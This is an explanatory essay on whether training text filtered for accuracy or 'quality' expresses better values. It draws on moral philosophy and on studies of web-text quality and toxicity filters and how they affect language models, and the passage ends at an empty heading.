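# Does accurate text express better values? Factual and moral reliability in judgements of data quality

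## Why accurate text is taken to express good values

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in passages that people have written. The open web has more text than anyone could read, including a lot of spam, broken page fragments and abuse, so the people who assemble training text use data-quality heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding which text is good enough to train on. One common heuristic is to prefer text that resembles an encyclopedia, newspaper, book or journal article. Such text has usually passed through an editorial mechanism, which is a procedure, such as fact-checking, peer review or a style rule, that changes or screens text before publication. Its factual claims therefore tend to be more trustworthy than those in an anonymous comment thread.

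People who hold this belief often also believe that factually accurate text will be less bigoted and express sounder views on how people should treat one another. The two beliefs need separate evidence. A model picks up attitudes as well as facts from its training text, so a builder who checks the text only for accuracy and assumes its values are good may end up with a model whose attitudes nobody examined.

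### How text gets into a model

Builders begin with data selection, deciding which documents go into the training set. They often use a quality filter, a program that scores documents for quality and discards those below a threshold. Pretraining, the largest stage, comes next. The model runs through this very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its guesses about the next word. In fine-tuning, builders train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *Language Models*, an introduction for general readers, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain that models seem to encode patterns in their training text rather than an exact copy of it. A false claim repeated often enough, such as that vaccines cause autism, can become one of those patterns.

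A German project shows all three stages on a small scale. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) scored about 500 million German web documents for coherence, information value and educational quality (textbook-like clarity). About 5% passed all three. They pretrained small models on this core, repeating it between three and four times, and compared them with models trained on a single pass through a much larger random sample. The models trained on the core scored about 5 points higher on average across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and the ability to continue a passage. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on 52,000 pairs of German instructions and answers.

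So filtering for informative, textbook-like prose can make a model more capable, at least at this size, but whether it also gives the model better values is a separate question.

### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Editors check edited text before it appears.
2. Checking makes text more accurate.
3. More accurate text is better text.
4. Better text expresses better values.

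The conclusion is that anyone who trains a model on edited text gives it better values. The claims about checking are plausible as generalisations, although "check" can mean anything from correcting the spelling to contacting every source. The problem is that "better" changes meaning during the argument. Accurate text is better in the sense that it is more useful as a source of information, but the claim that better text expresses better values is not obviously true unless "better text" means something closer to "more decent text".

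Suppose "better" has the same meaning throughout the argument. If it means "more accurate", the last line becomes the claim that more accurate text expresses better values, which is what the argument was meant to show. If it means "morally better", the last line becomes a truism, and the line before it becomes the claim that accurate text is morally better. Either way, the argument needs the empirical premise that accuracy and good values tend to occur together, which checking facts cannot establish. In machine learning, "better" text can also mean text that produces a model with higher test scores. The German results establish an improvement in this sense but leave open whether the text is morally better.

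Hardly anyone writes out the four lines. Writers usually make the step to values in a subordinate clause, and Aynetdinov and colleagues give a careful example. They write that their filters favour educational and informative content, "which may reduce certain risks compared to unfiltered web data". They present this as a conjecture and say that they cannot guarantee it, that good educational material can still carry social biases, and that repeating the same documents many times might amplify those biases. They did not test their models for toxic output, demographic bias or harmful stereotypes.

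Alan Thompson (2021), a consultant who writes about AI, hedged less in an essay on the quality of training data. He listed 23 sources that developers had used to train language models and gave each a single tick or cross under the heading "High quality with low controversy?" Wikipedia, medical papers and patents got ticks. The general web crawl, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron got crosses. Because he used one mark for two properties, he could not record that a source was both high in quality and controversial. PhilPapers, an archive of philosophy papers, got a tick, which is odd because philosophy papers are largely about contested questions.

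Thompson then argued that developers who left out sources such as YouTube comments and the message board 4chan had already moved their models some way towards what he called *bonum*, the ultimate good, perhaps by accident. He thought this was not enough and proposed giving very high weight to a handful of authors he considered good, among them the Dalai Lama and Ralph Waldo Emerson. In a note of March 2022 he withdrew this position, saying he now wanted a model to know about everything, including Nazi Germany and 4chan, before fine-tuning.

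Serrano and colleagues describe how critics are tempted to treat accuracy and good values as one thing. People group misinformation and hate speech together under "data quality" and then call for better data, on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". This treats two problems as one. A builder might want to keep out both a false date and an expression of contempt for a minority, but a procedure that catches the first will not necessarily catch the second. In their view, deciding what counts as better training data is "a subjective question of values and norms", and they note that common quality filters do not even match truthfulness well.

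### Four terms and a standard

A sentence from an invented estate history shows the difference between factual and moral reliability: "The overseer flogged 212 workers in 1890, and the estate was the better for it."

*Factual reliability* is how far a reader can trust a text's statements of fact. Here it depends on whether he flogged 212 workers in that year, and perhaps on whether the harvest went up. *Moral reliability* is how far a reader should rely on the moral judgements and attitudes a text expresses. *Moral content* is what the text states or implies about what is right, wrong or owed, and to whom. The invented sentence implies that flogging workers is acceptable if the estate gains by it. *Tone* is how the text sounds, which here is calm and rather formal. Adding obscenities throughout would change the tone but keep the moral content. Correcting 212 to 221 would make the sentence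 more accurate but would not improve its moral content. Tone and moral content sometimes overlap, as in a slur, which is rude and also implies contempt for a group of people, but usually one can change without the other.

To call the values in a text bad, an assessor needs a standard, and taking it from one moral theory would beg the question against everybody who holds another. The philosopher Michael Cholbi makes the related point that the conditions for counting as a moral expert are not independent of moral theory. A workable alternative is to rely on wrongs that nearly everyone now condemns, whatever their theory, such as slavery, torturing children for fun or killing people for their ethnicity. A text that approves of any of these expresses bad values on any view worth considering. Abortion, eating meat and capital punishment are contested, so a fair assessor flags them as such and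 does not score a text for taking a side.

People also dispute which moral questions are settled. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* defends the view that supporters of gender equality and marriage equality can now reasonably deny that their opponents are just as likely to be right. On that view, the list of wrongs that can be used to judge training text grows longer. The short list is safer, but it is coarse and misses subtler faults. It also reflects present agreement, which is not the same as moral truth, since large majorities once accepted slavery.

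### "Is", "ought" and words that do both jobs

The classic reason for doubting that accuracy brings good values with it comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that no set of purely factual premises logically entails a moral conclusion. For example, "Hens suffer in small cages" does not entail "Farmers ought not to keep hens in small cages" without a moral premise, such as that people ought not to cause suffering for a small gain. Fact-checkers can investigate whether hens suffer, but their methods don't test the moral premise, so two writers who agree on every fact about hens can reach opposite conclusions. Facts still matter to moral judgements, since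 a false factual premise joined to a sound moral one can produce a bad verdict.

Thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once, are the standard complication. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" do little more than evaluate. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "kind", "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples of thick terms, and traces the label to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Hilary Putnam emphasized such words in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel condemns him while also reporting something about him that evidence can confirm or refute.

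Philippa Foot had earlier used the word "rude" to challenge the gap between description and evaluation. She argued that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, so an evaluation appears to follow from a description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists this argument among the main reasons for philosophers' interest in such words. One reply to Foot is that someone might accept all the facts about offence and still decline to use the word because they reject the etiquette behind it.

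On the view that a thick term is a description with a separable evaluation attached, a fact-check tests only the description. On Putnam's view the two cannot be separated, so anyone who checks whether "cruel" fits the monarch is already making a moral judgement, and some fact-checking would examine values after all. This would give the inference from accurate text to good values some support, but only for the thick terms that a writer chooses to print. If the writer chose "strict" instead, or an editor cut "torture" before publication, a fact-checker may never consider whether the harsher word was accurate.

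### Why a moral source is harder to check

Philosophers who study moral testimony, the practice of taking someone's word on a moral question, have their own reasons for treating factual and moral reliability differently. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, begins with an everyday contrast. You may simply believe a friend's answer about whether animals can suffer, but many people feel that something has gone wrong if you simply believe her answer about whether it is permissible to eat them. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* draws the same contrast with a geography example: nobody minds when Luc learns that Tartu is in Estonia solely from Sarah, a geography expert.

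Part of the explanation concerns how we check expertise. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Sarah McGrath's 2008 argument that real experts are easiest to identify where we have an independent check, "one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who is getting things right. McGrath held that we have no such check for moral expertise. Lackey adds that in disputed fields, disagreement tends to spread to related questions and to who the experts are.

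Auditing a newspaper would make the difference clear. An auditor could pick 500 of its factual claims at random, check them against land registers, court files and river gauges, and publish an error rate that even the paper's critics would have to take seriously. Auditing its moral judgements in the same way would require an answer key, and the only key available is somebody's moral judgement. The newspaper could test itself against its own convictions, but Lackey shows why passing that test would prove little. A woman raised among white supremacists may sincerely conclude that the group's teachings survive her most careful reflection, because the group's beliefs supplied the framework in which she reflects.

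There are good replies to this. Hills grants that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts, but points out that someone with a moral question needs only a person who is right about that question, who may not be so hard to find. Worries about disagreement also count against one's own judgement as much as anyone else's. (Hills herself explains the oddity mainly in terms of moral understanding, the ability to explain why something is wrong and to judge a similar new case, which a bare verdict does not pass on.) McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, goes further and argues that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they pass on justification. That is compatible with McGrath's point, because a reliable moral source might pass on justified belief while we remain unsure which sources are reliable.

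Moral claims are generally harder to check than factual ones, but they are not impossible to check, and some factual claims are difficult too. Whether capital punishment deters crime is a factual question, and most of us would hesitate to settle it on one person's word. Yet nobody needs an expert to see what is wrong with a text that praises slavery. The difficulty is greatest on contested moral questions.

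Alvin Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions, which Lackey discusses, helps explain why edited text can look more dependable on moral questions than it is. The primary question in a field might be whether abortion is wrong. The secondary questions concern the state of the debate, such as which arguments people have offered, what evidence there is, and who has replied to whom. An encyclopedia article can be excellent on the secondary questions without answering the primary one, so its quality is a reason to trust only its facts about moral opinion.

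### The best case for the inference

Still, the belief that accurate text has better values is not foolish, and at least three things speak for it.

Some moral errors rest on false beliefs about facts. In one example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, John believes he ought to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, but does not know which one that is. Stephanie, who works in the non-profit sector, tells him. He now reaches the right conclusion about where to give, though his principles have not changed. Similarly, a person who thinks cruelty is wrong but believes that animals feel nothing will tolerate practices they would condemn if they had accurate information.

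A second reader can also correct bias. In the same paper, John has to grade an essay by a student who has disrupted his class all semester. He knows that only merit should count but doubts that he can be fair, so he asks Stephanie what grade the essay deserves. Publications that have a second person read every article have a similar check, and a reader who catches a wrong date may also catch a spiteful adjective.

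Accuracy and good values may also have a common cause. An institution with the money, training and reputation to care about accuracy may care about decency for some of the same reasons, including fear of lawsuits and of losing subscribers. Accurate text would then express better values on average, even though accuracy did nothing to improve them.

All three are reasons to expect some association, but none shows how strong it is. The first applies only where the bad verdict depended on a false fact. The estate history could describe every lashing accurately and still reach a bad verdict. A collection of true sentences can also be biased. Serrano and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave translation programs sentences of the form "[neutral pronoun] is an engineer", from languages without gendered pronouns. The English translations favoured "he", often by far more than the actual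 share of men in the occupation. The likely cause is an imbalance in how many training sentences linked men and women to each profession, which could arise even if every sentence were true.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a builder has 1,000 documents, of which 600 are accurate and 500 express acceptable values. The builder keeps only the accurate ones. What share of those 600 expresses acceptable values?

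The two totals are not enough to determine whether filtering for accuracy changes the share of documents with acceptable values. If accuracy and acceptable values are independent, half of the accurate documents are acceptable, the same share as in the whole collection. That is 300 out of 600, so filtering leaves the share at 50%.

Now suppose the optimists are right that the traits go together, and 360 of the 600 accurate documents are acceptable:

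| | Acceptable values | Objectionable values | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate (kept) | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Inaccurate (discarded) | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The acceptable share rises from 50% to 60%, but 240 accurate and objectionable documents remain, and the builder has also discarded 140 documents whose values were fine. If the builder then repeats the smaller collection to make up for the lost volume, as in the German project, the model trains on each of those 240 documents several times.

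With the same totals, the share of accurate documents with acceptable values could be anywhere from 17% (100 of 600, if all the inaccurate documents had acceptable values) to 83% (500 of 600, if none did). Finding where a real collection falls in that range requires examining the values in its documents, not just measuring accuracy more precisely.

The example covers selecting documents but not editing them. If the builder instead kept all 1,000 and corrected every factual error in the 400 inaccurate ones, the whole collection would become accurate, but the acceptable share would change only where a correction also changed a moral judgement in the text. Even a strong association between accuracy and good values therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting a text's facts will make its values good.

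### What an editorial mechanism can do to moral content

The remaining question is how a given mechanism affects the moral content of a text. Suppose a reporter files the sentence "Migrants commit most of the burglaries in this town, and the guards were right to rough them up", with an obscenity in front of "migrants". Checking or editing might do any of five things to this sentence.

- Remove a false premise. A fact-checker looks up the burglary figures, finds that migrants commit few of them, and strikes the claim. The approval of the guards has lost its support, although the editor may still leave it standing.
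- Check the conduct behind the text. An editor asks whether the reporter paid witnesses, or whether a detainee agreed to an interview. This concerns how people behaved while producing the article, and the article may come through without a word altered.
- Choose evaluative words. The editor can keep "rough up" or replace it with "beat" or "abuse". The events stay the same and the reader gets a different judgement of them.
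- Withhold or attribute moral claims. The editor cuts "were right to", or writes that the mayor considered the guards justified. The newspaper no longer asserts the view, and in the attributed version readers still meet it.
- Change tone alone. The editor deletes the obscenity. The sentence is now polite enough to print, and it approves of the same beating.

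## What a web-text quality filter selects

A quality filter can only keep or drop pages that are already public, whereas an editor can change a sentence before it appears. The best-documented quality filter is the one OpenAI built for GPT-3, a language model it described in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and tried it on school newspapers, professional news, exam essays and prize-winning books. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the study is still useful because it directly tested whether such a filter selects factually reliable text.

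### How the GPT-3 filter scores a page

The method starts with one set of text labelled good and another labelled bad. For the good set, Gururangan and colleagues sampled 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 (a collection of copyrighted e-books that circulated as a torrent) and OpenWebText (web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes). For the bad set, they took 240 million words at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without anyone reading the pages to check that they were bad.

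They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting things into two classes. The program counts the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in each document. Training gives each word or pair a weight, which is roughly positive if it is typical of the good pile and negative if it is typical of the crawl. To score a new document, the program adds up the weights of everything in it to get a total, *z*, and converts this to a number between 0 and 1:

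score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The researchers call this score the probability that the document is "high quality", though it literally estimates the probability that the document came from the good pile. On text held back from training, the filter identified the right pile about 92% of the time.

This calculation does not check whether a statement is true. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in the middle of a sentence about a vaccine replaces one word and two word pairs, which would barely change the score of a long article.

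The filter's examples of good text were also not consistently fact-checked, so even a perfect imitation of them would not be a collection of fact-checked text. The most common authors in Books3 write romance, mysteries and children's books, and editors do not fact-check the plot of a romance. OpenWebText reflects what was popular on Reddit, and its ten most common sites include the Daily Mail as well as the BBC and Reuters.

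### Which school newspapers score well

To see whose writing the filter would keep, the researchers collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 on the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers. The filter gave a score of 0.001 to an interview with a graduating senior, who advised younger students to stay awake and hand in their work. It gave 0.99 to a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick, though both articles may have been accurate.

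Subject matter had a large effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food, after the researchers controlled for length and the use of pronouns. Pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using the first or second person subtracted 5.

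Location had a smaller effect. The researchers averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and ran a regression on the characteristics of the school and its surroundings. Any one of these differences went with an average score about one point higher:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
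- four times as many students

Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another is in an entirely rural county where 15% do. If the urban school also has four times as many students and the homes around it cost four times as much, the regression predicts a combined gap of about 13 points.

Still, all of these characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (R² = 0.14), so a school's location is a poor guide to how its newspaper will score. It is also hard to say which characteristic matters, because home values and rurality were no longer statistically significant once the researchers added the local Republican vote share. I would expect this with such closely correlated variables. The safest reading is that the filter gives somewhat higher scores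 to writing from wealthy, urban, educated places. Nobody rated the articles for accuracy or for the attitudes they expressed, so this difference is not evidence that rural students write less accurately or express worse attitudes.

### Reliable and unreliable news

In the most relevant test, Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 professional news articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, through a published list of outlets. If the filter selected factually reliable text, the first group should have scored higher.

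The two sets of scores were almost identical. The researchers compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the cutoff where the shares of the two groups scoring below it differ most. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found 8.5% of the time (p = 0.085), so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The study found no statistically significant difference, but it was large enough to detect a useful one. The p-value and sample sizes imply that, wherever a builder set the threshold, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points. With about a sixth more articles, the same gap would have been statistically significant but still too small to be much use.

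The ratings are a bigger limitation because they describe outlets, not articles. Even an unreliable outlet can print correct football scores. Suppose that 90% of articles from reliable outlets are accurate, compared with 60% from unreliable ones. If a filter passed accurate articles 7 points more often than inaccurate ones, the gap between the outlets would be only about 2 points. This test could therefore mostly hide a modest preference for accurate articles. Articles from the same outlet also share writers and subjects, so generalising to other outlets is riskier than the total of 17,600 articles suggests.

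The comparison also covered only news, so it didn't test whether the filter makes a web crawl more accurate on average by removing spam. The filter may well do so, but the results give a builder no reason to think that the news it keeps comes from the more reliable outlets.

False claims in the style of political news can score very well. One article from an unreliable outlet, which scored 0.93, claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people by pushing grocery stores to ban them. Another, which scored 0.98, opened with official US birth figures and went on to call the pandemic a government "psy-op". The researchers picked these articles as examples, so they don't show how common such cases are.

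The filter's scores also did not closely match other judgements of quality. Across 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the correlation between the examiners' marks and the filter's scores was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction.

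All of this fits a filter that responds to topic and style. It also reveals a problem with the argument from accuracy to values, even before values are considered. The argument starts from the premise that editors check text, but the filter selects web pages that resemble edited text, and a page can resemble a newspaper article without anyone having checked it.

### Other filters, other topics

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters that developers had used to select for quality or to detect English. They ran them on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. Several of the quality filters behaved like topic filters, and the topics depended on which texts had served as good examples. Filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or cited by Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media sites. A filter trained on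 Wikipedia itself favoured sites about research, film and music.

These preferences affected some occupations much more than others. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-style filter, 38% of the pages by news correspondents remained. When they instead removed the bottom tenth, they lost 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although the relationship was small.

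Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', even within the same topic. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since organisations may have more editorial resources. A set of simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more symbols and numbers. The study did not record which organisations employed editors, but this result is another reason not to treat a high score as a sign that somebody edited the page.

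### From "like Wikipedia" to "educational"

Builders have since changed the criteria their filters use. A prominent example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024. Its researchers had Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, ran it on a much larger collection, and kept the pages that scored at least 3 out of 5.

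The prompt they gave Llama 3 lists the criteria for each of five points. A page gets the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even alongside advertising, and the second for more educational material, even if this is superficial or disorganised. It gets the third if it is coherent and introduces concepts from school curricula, the fourth if it is clear, focused and similar to a textbook chapter, and the fifth if it is outstanding teaching material at primary or grade-school level.

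This is a more demanding standard than sharing vocabulary with Wikipedia, but none of the points explicitly depends on whether the page is true. The only criterion that might bear on the page's moral views is whether it is appropriate for educational use. A well-organised lesson on racial hierarchy from a 1920s textbook would fit much of the prompt's wording. Llama 3 might still give a low rating to that lesson, or to a page of obvious falsehoods, but that would depend on its own training.

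The good examples have changed too. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) describes DCLM, a widely used public dataset whose filter took its good examples from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from a collection of instructions and answers. The link to professional editing has largely disappeared in these examples.

Their main finding also complicates the idea that filters select whatever most resembles the good examples. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a document by its likelihood in the good set divided by its likelihood in the general web crawl. Suppose document A has a likelihood of 8 in the good set and 4 in the crawl, in arbitrary units, while document B has 3 and 1. A is more typical of the good set, but B ranks higher because its ratio is 3 and A's is 2. A document can therefore rank highly largely because it is unlike ordinary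 web text.

The researchers trained small models on increasingly selective portions of a web crawl. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on a test of school science questions, but it often made them worse at predicting the text in the good set, sometimes worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. In one experiment, the researchers built a large "good" set by filtering, then used it to filter the crawl again. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8% on the science test, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the good set.

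These filters select pages for the features that distinguish the good examples from the rest of the web, so the selected pages may not resemble those examples in other ways. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing bad pages. The researchers conclude that this kind of quality is "closely related to stylistic or domain similarity". They measured test scores and text prediction, but not whether the selected pages were more truthful. But if filtered text can become less like the good examples even as test scores improve, a builder can't assume that it is as accurate as they are.

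### Accuracy and sensitivity in a single score

Some newer systems rate several qualities separately, which should help. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate documents from 1 to 5 on thirteen criteria, including accuracy, style consistency and "sensitivity", and give each document an overall score. They trained a small model to reproduce the ratings and used it to label a large body of web text. A model trained on documents with an overall score of 5 averaged 49.1 across ten tests, compared with 44.9 for a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

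A document earns a high accuracy rating by having few errors of grammar, reference and spelling and by being precise in its expression. This is closer to copy-editing than to fact-checking, so a fluently written falsehood could get full marks. The names of the criteria might still lead a builder to think that the overall score combines factual reliability ("accuracy") with moral reliability ("sensitivity"). Even a score that did this would have the same problem as Thompson's single tick or cross for quality and controversy.

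The researchers used the same shortcut when they checked their prompt. They compared GPT-4's ratings with those of five people on a small set of documents and found more than 95% agreement. For accuracy, they took the documents meant to rate highly from academic journals, technical manuals and professional reports, and those meant to rate poorly from social media, personal blogs and informal emails. Agreement on such clear-cut cases doesn't show that the ratings can distinguish an accurate journal article from an inaccurate one.

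"Sensitivity" is supposed to measure how appropriately a text handles sensitive topics and how little inappropriate content it has, but a text can score well by not raising such topics at all. A string of random characters got 5 for sensitivity and 1 for everything else. A batch of text messages telling people they had won £1,000 and should call a number to claim it also got 5, although such messages are a common scam. Online retail text averaged 4.95 and text about government averaged 4.68, a difference Peng and colleagues think is probably related to politically sensitive subjects. If they are right, a text can lose marks for its topic, whatever it says.

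The overall score also correlates much more strongly with some criteria than with others, at 0.84 for style consistency, 0.81 for accuracy and 0.53 for sensitivity. One likely reason for the lower figure for sensitivity is that nearly every text scores close to 5 on it, which leaves little variation for the overall score to reflect. Keeping the thirteen ratings separate would let a builder see some of this, but none of them would measure whether a text is true or whether its moral judgements are sound.

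### Filters that look for offensive text

Builders worried about objectionable text often add filters designed to catch it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. They ran the filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or regional origin.

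The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The slur list flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%), which the researchers attribute to its lack of slurs and other terms associated with transgender people.

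Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, a simple word list catches mentions of some groups much more often than others. The percentages cover only those flagged sentences, so they don't measure how much of all web text about each group the filters would remove. The audit also counted any text that mentions a group, whether or not its members wrote it.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. One such sentence, apparently from a review, named a drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters. But all four filters passed an advertisement for sexual webcam performers that one of the students considered objectifying. The 88.5% figure may not generalise, because there were only two readers and the researchers had deliberately chosen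 extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Still, the examples show that a list of words is a poor test of moral content, because the same word can appear in an insult, a medical explanation or a sympathetic account of somebody's life.

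## What filtered and curated text does to a model's toxicity

The audits in the previous section examined the text that filters keep or remove. Finding out how that text affects a model is expensive, because researchers have to train several models that differ only in their training text. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 such models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured how well the models answered questions and how often they produced toxic text.

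A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how rude, profane, insulting or threatening a text is. It mainly measures tone, so it is a poor measure of values. Still, Longpre and colleagues found no sign that training on text resembling encyclopedias and books makes a model less abusive, and some sign that it makes a model more abusive. If accurate text brings good values with it, such training should at least reduce abuse.

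### The filters and the tests

They started from two public collections. C4 is a cleaned-up snapshot of Common Crawl from 2019, and the Pile combines 22 sources, including books, Wikipedia, research papers, court opinions and computer code. They changed these collections in several ways:

- **Quality filter.** A classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model scored how closely each document resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The researchers discarded the lowest-quality documents, using four different thresholds.
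- **Toxicity filter.** Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave each document a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The researchers discarded documents above a threshold, and tried five thresholds.
- **Inverse filters.** They also did the reverse, discarding the *highest*-quality or the *least* toxic documents.
- **Missing sources.** They sorted the Pile into nine groups, such as books and Wikipedia, and trained a model without each group in turn.

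To measure toxic generation, they gave each model the first halves of sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) and had it continue each one 25 times. They recorded how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, separately for toxic and harmless prompts. They also used prompts about gender, race and religion, for which they recorded the average share of toxic continuations. They again scored toxicity with Perspective, using a cutoff of 0.5.

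The table gives some of the results for C4, as percentage changes from a model trained on the whole collection.

| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Question answering | Toxic generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5 | +7.3 |
| Quality, second | 84% | +1.0 | +10.4 |
| Quality, third | 73% | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 | +9.6 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 | +9.7 |
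| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7 | −52.1 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 | +15.6 |

The toxic-generation figures match the average percentage change across the three measures, so +10 means about a tenth more toxic output than before, not a rise of ten percentage points.

Quality filtering improved average question-answering performance at every threshold, even though it left less text to train on. Performance improved most on academic and biomedical questions, by about 6% under the mildest filter. It got worse at every threshold on questions about books, which is odd because the filter favours text resembling books. The models also generated more toxic text at every threshold.

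The toxicity filter had the opposite effects. At its strictest it halved toxic generation, but the models answered questions less well, perhaps partly because they had less text to learn from. They were also worse at recognising toxic text after being fine-tuned for that task. The models that did best at it were trained on text from the inverse toxicity filter, which had raised the proportion of toxic text. Developers who want a model to recognise toxic text may therefore want to leave some in its training data.

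### Books and Wikipedia

In both C4 and the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. They were also longer, by a factor of 2.5 in C4 and 3.5 in the Pile.

Books probably explain much of this. Within the Pile, books had the highest quality scores after Wikipedia, but also the most profanity, toxicity and sexual content. A crime novel, for example, can be well written and still contain pages of swearing. Research papers and biomedical articles got low quality scores, although they are the part of the Pile where expert checking is most common. The classifier's scores were therefore a poor guide to whether a text was polite or had been checked.

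Removing books, which made up only 7% of the text, lowered toxic generation by 6.2%. Removing the Pile's own selection from Common Crawl, which made up 27%, lowered it by just 2.1%. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2%, raised it by 4.2%. Builders treat both books and Wikipedia as models of good text, but here including books raised toxicity and including Wikipedia lowered it.

This does not show that professional editing makes text more toxic, because the books group included unpublished works that may never have had an editor, along with Books3 and classics from before 1919. Gehman and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in two small OpenAI models of about the same size. GPT-1, trained on unpublished books of the same kind, gave at least one toxic continuation for 60% of harmless prompts, while GPT-2, trained on web pages linked from Reddit, did so for 48%.

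Gehman and colleagues also tested CTRL, a Salesforce model that users can direct to write in the style of a particular source. Without a prompt, it produced much less toxic text in its Wikipedia mode than the other models did. Most of this advantage disappeared when it had to continue harmless sentences from the web. It gave at least one toxic continuation for 44% of them in Wikipedia mode, compared with 50% in web mode.

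### How firm these numbers are

When Longpre and colleagues applied an inverse quality filter, discarding the highest-quality quarter of C4, toxic generation rose by 9.7%, about as much as when they discarded the lowest-quality text. If high-quality text made the models more toxic, discarding it should have made them less toxic. They conclude that a single scale of quality cannot explain the results.

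One possible explanation is that the unfiltered model's toxicity reading was low by chance, which would make every other model look worse. The paper's tables provide some evidence for this. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the unfiltered C4 model produced toxic text 3.4% of the time in the quality-filtering results but 3.9% in the toxicity-filtering results. Using the toxicity-filtering readings as the baseline would reduce the four increases from 7–11% to about 3–6%, and the inverse filter's increase to about 4%.

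The figures for books and Wikipedia are also uncertain. On the same prompts, removing books cut toxic output from 4.6% (±0.7 points) to 4.0% (±0.8 points). The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

The safest reading is that selecting text for its resemblance to Wikipedia and books did not make these models less toxic, and may have made them slightly more so. This counts against the idea that good values come with quality. These doubts don't matter for the toxicity filter, because its effect is so much larger. Developers can make output less toxic by filtering for toxicity, but not by filtering for quality.

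### Company filings

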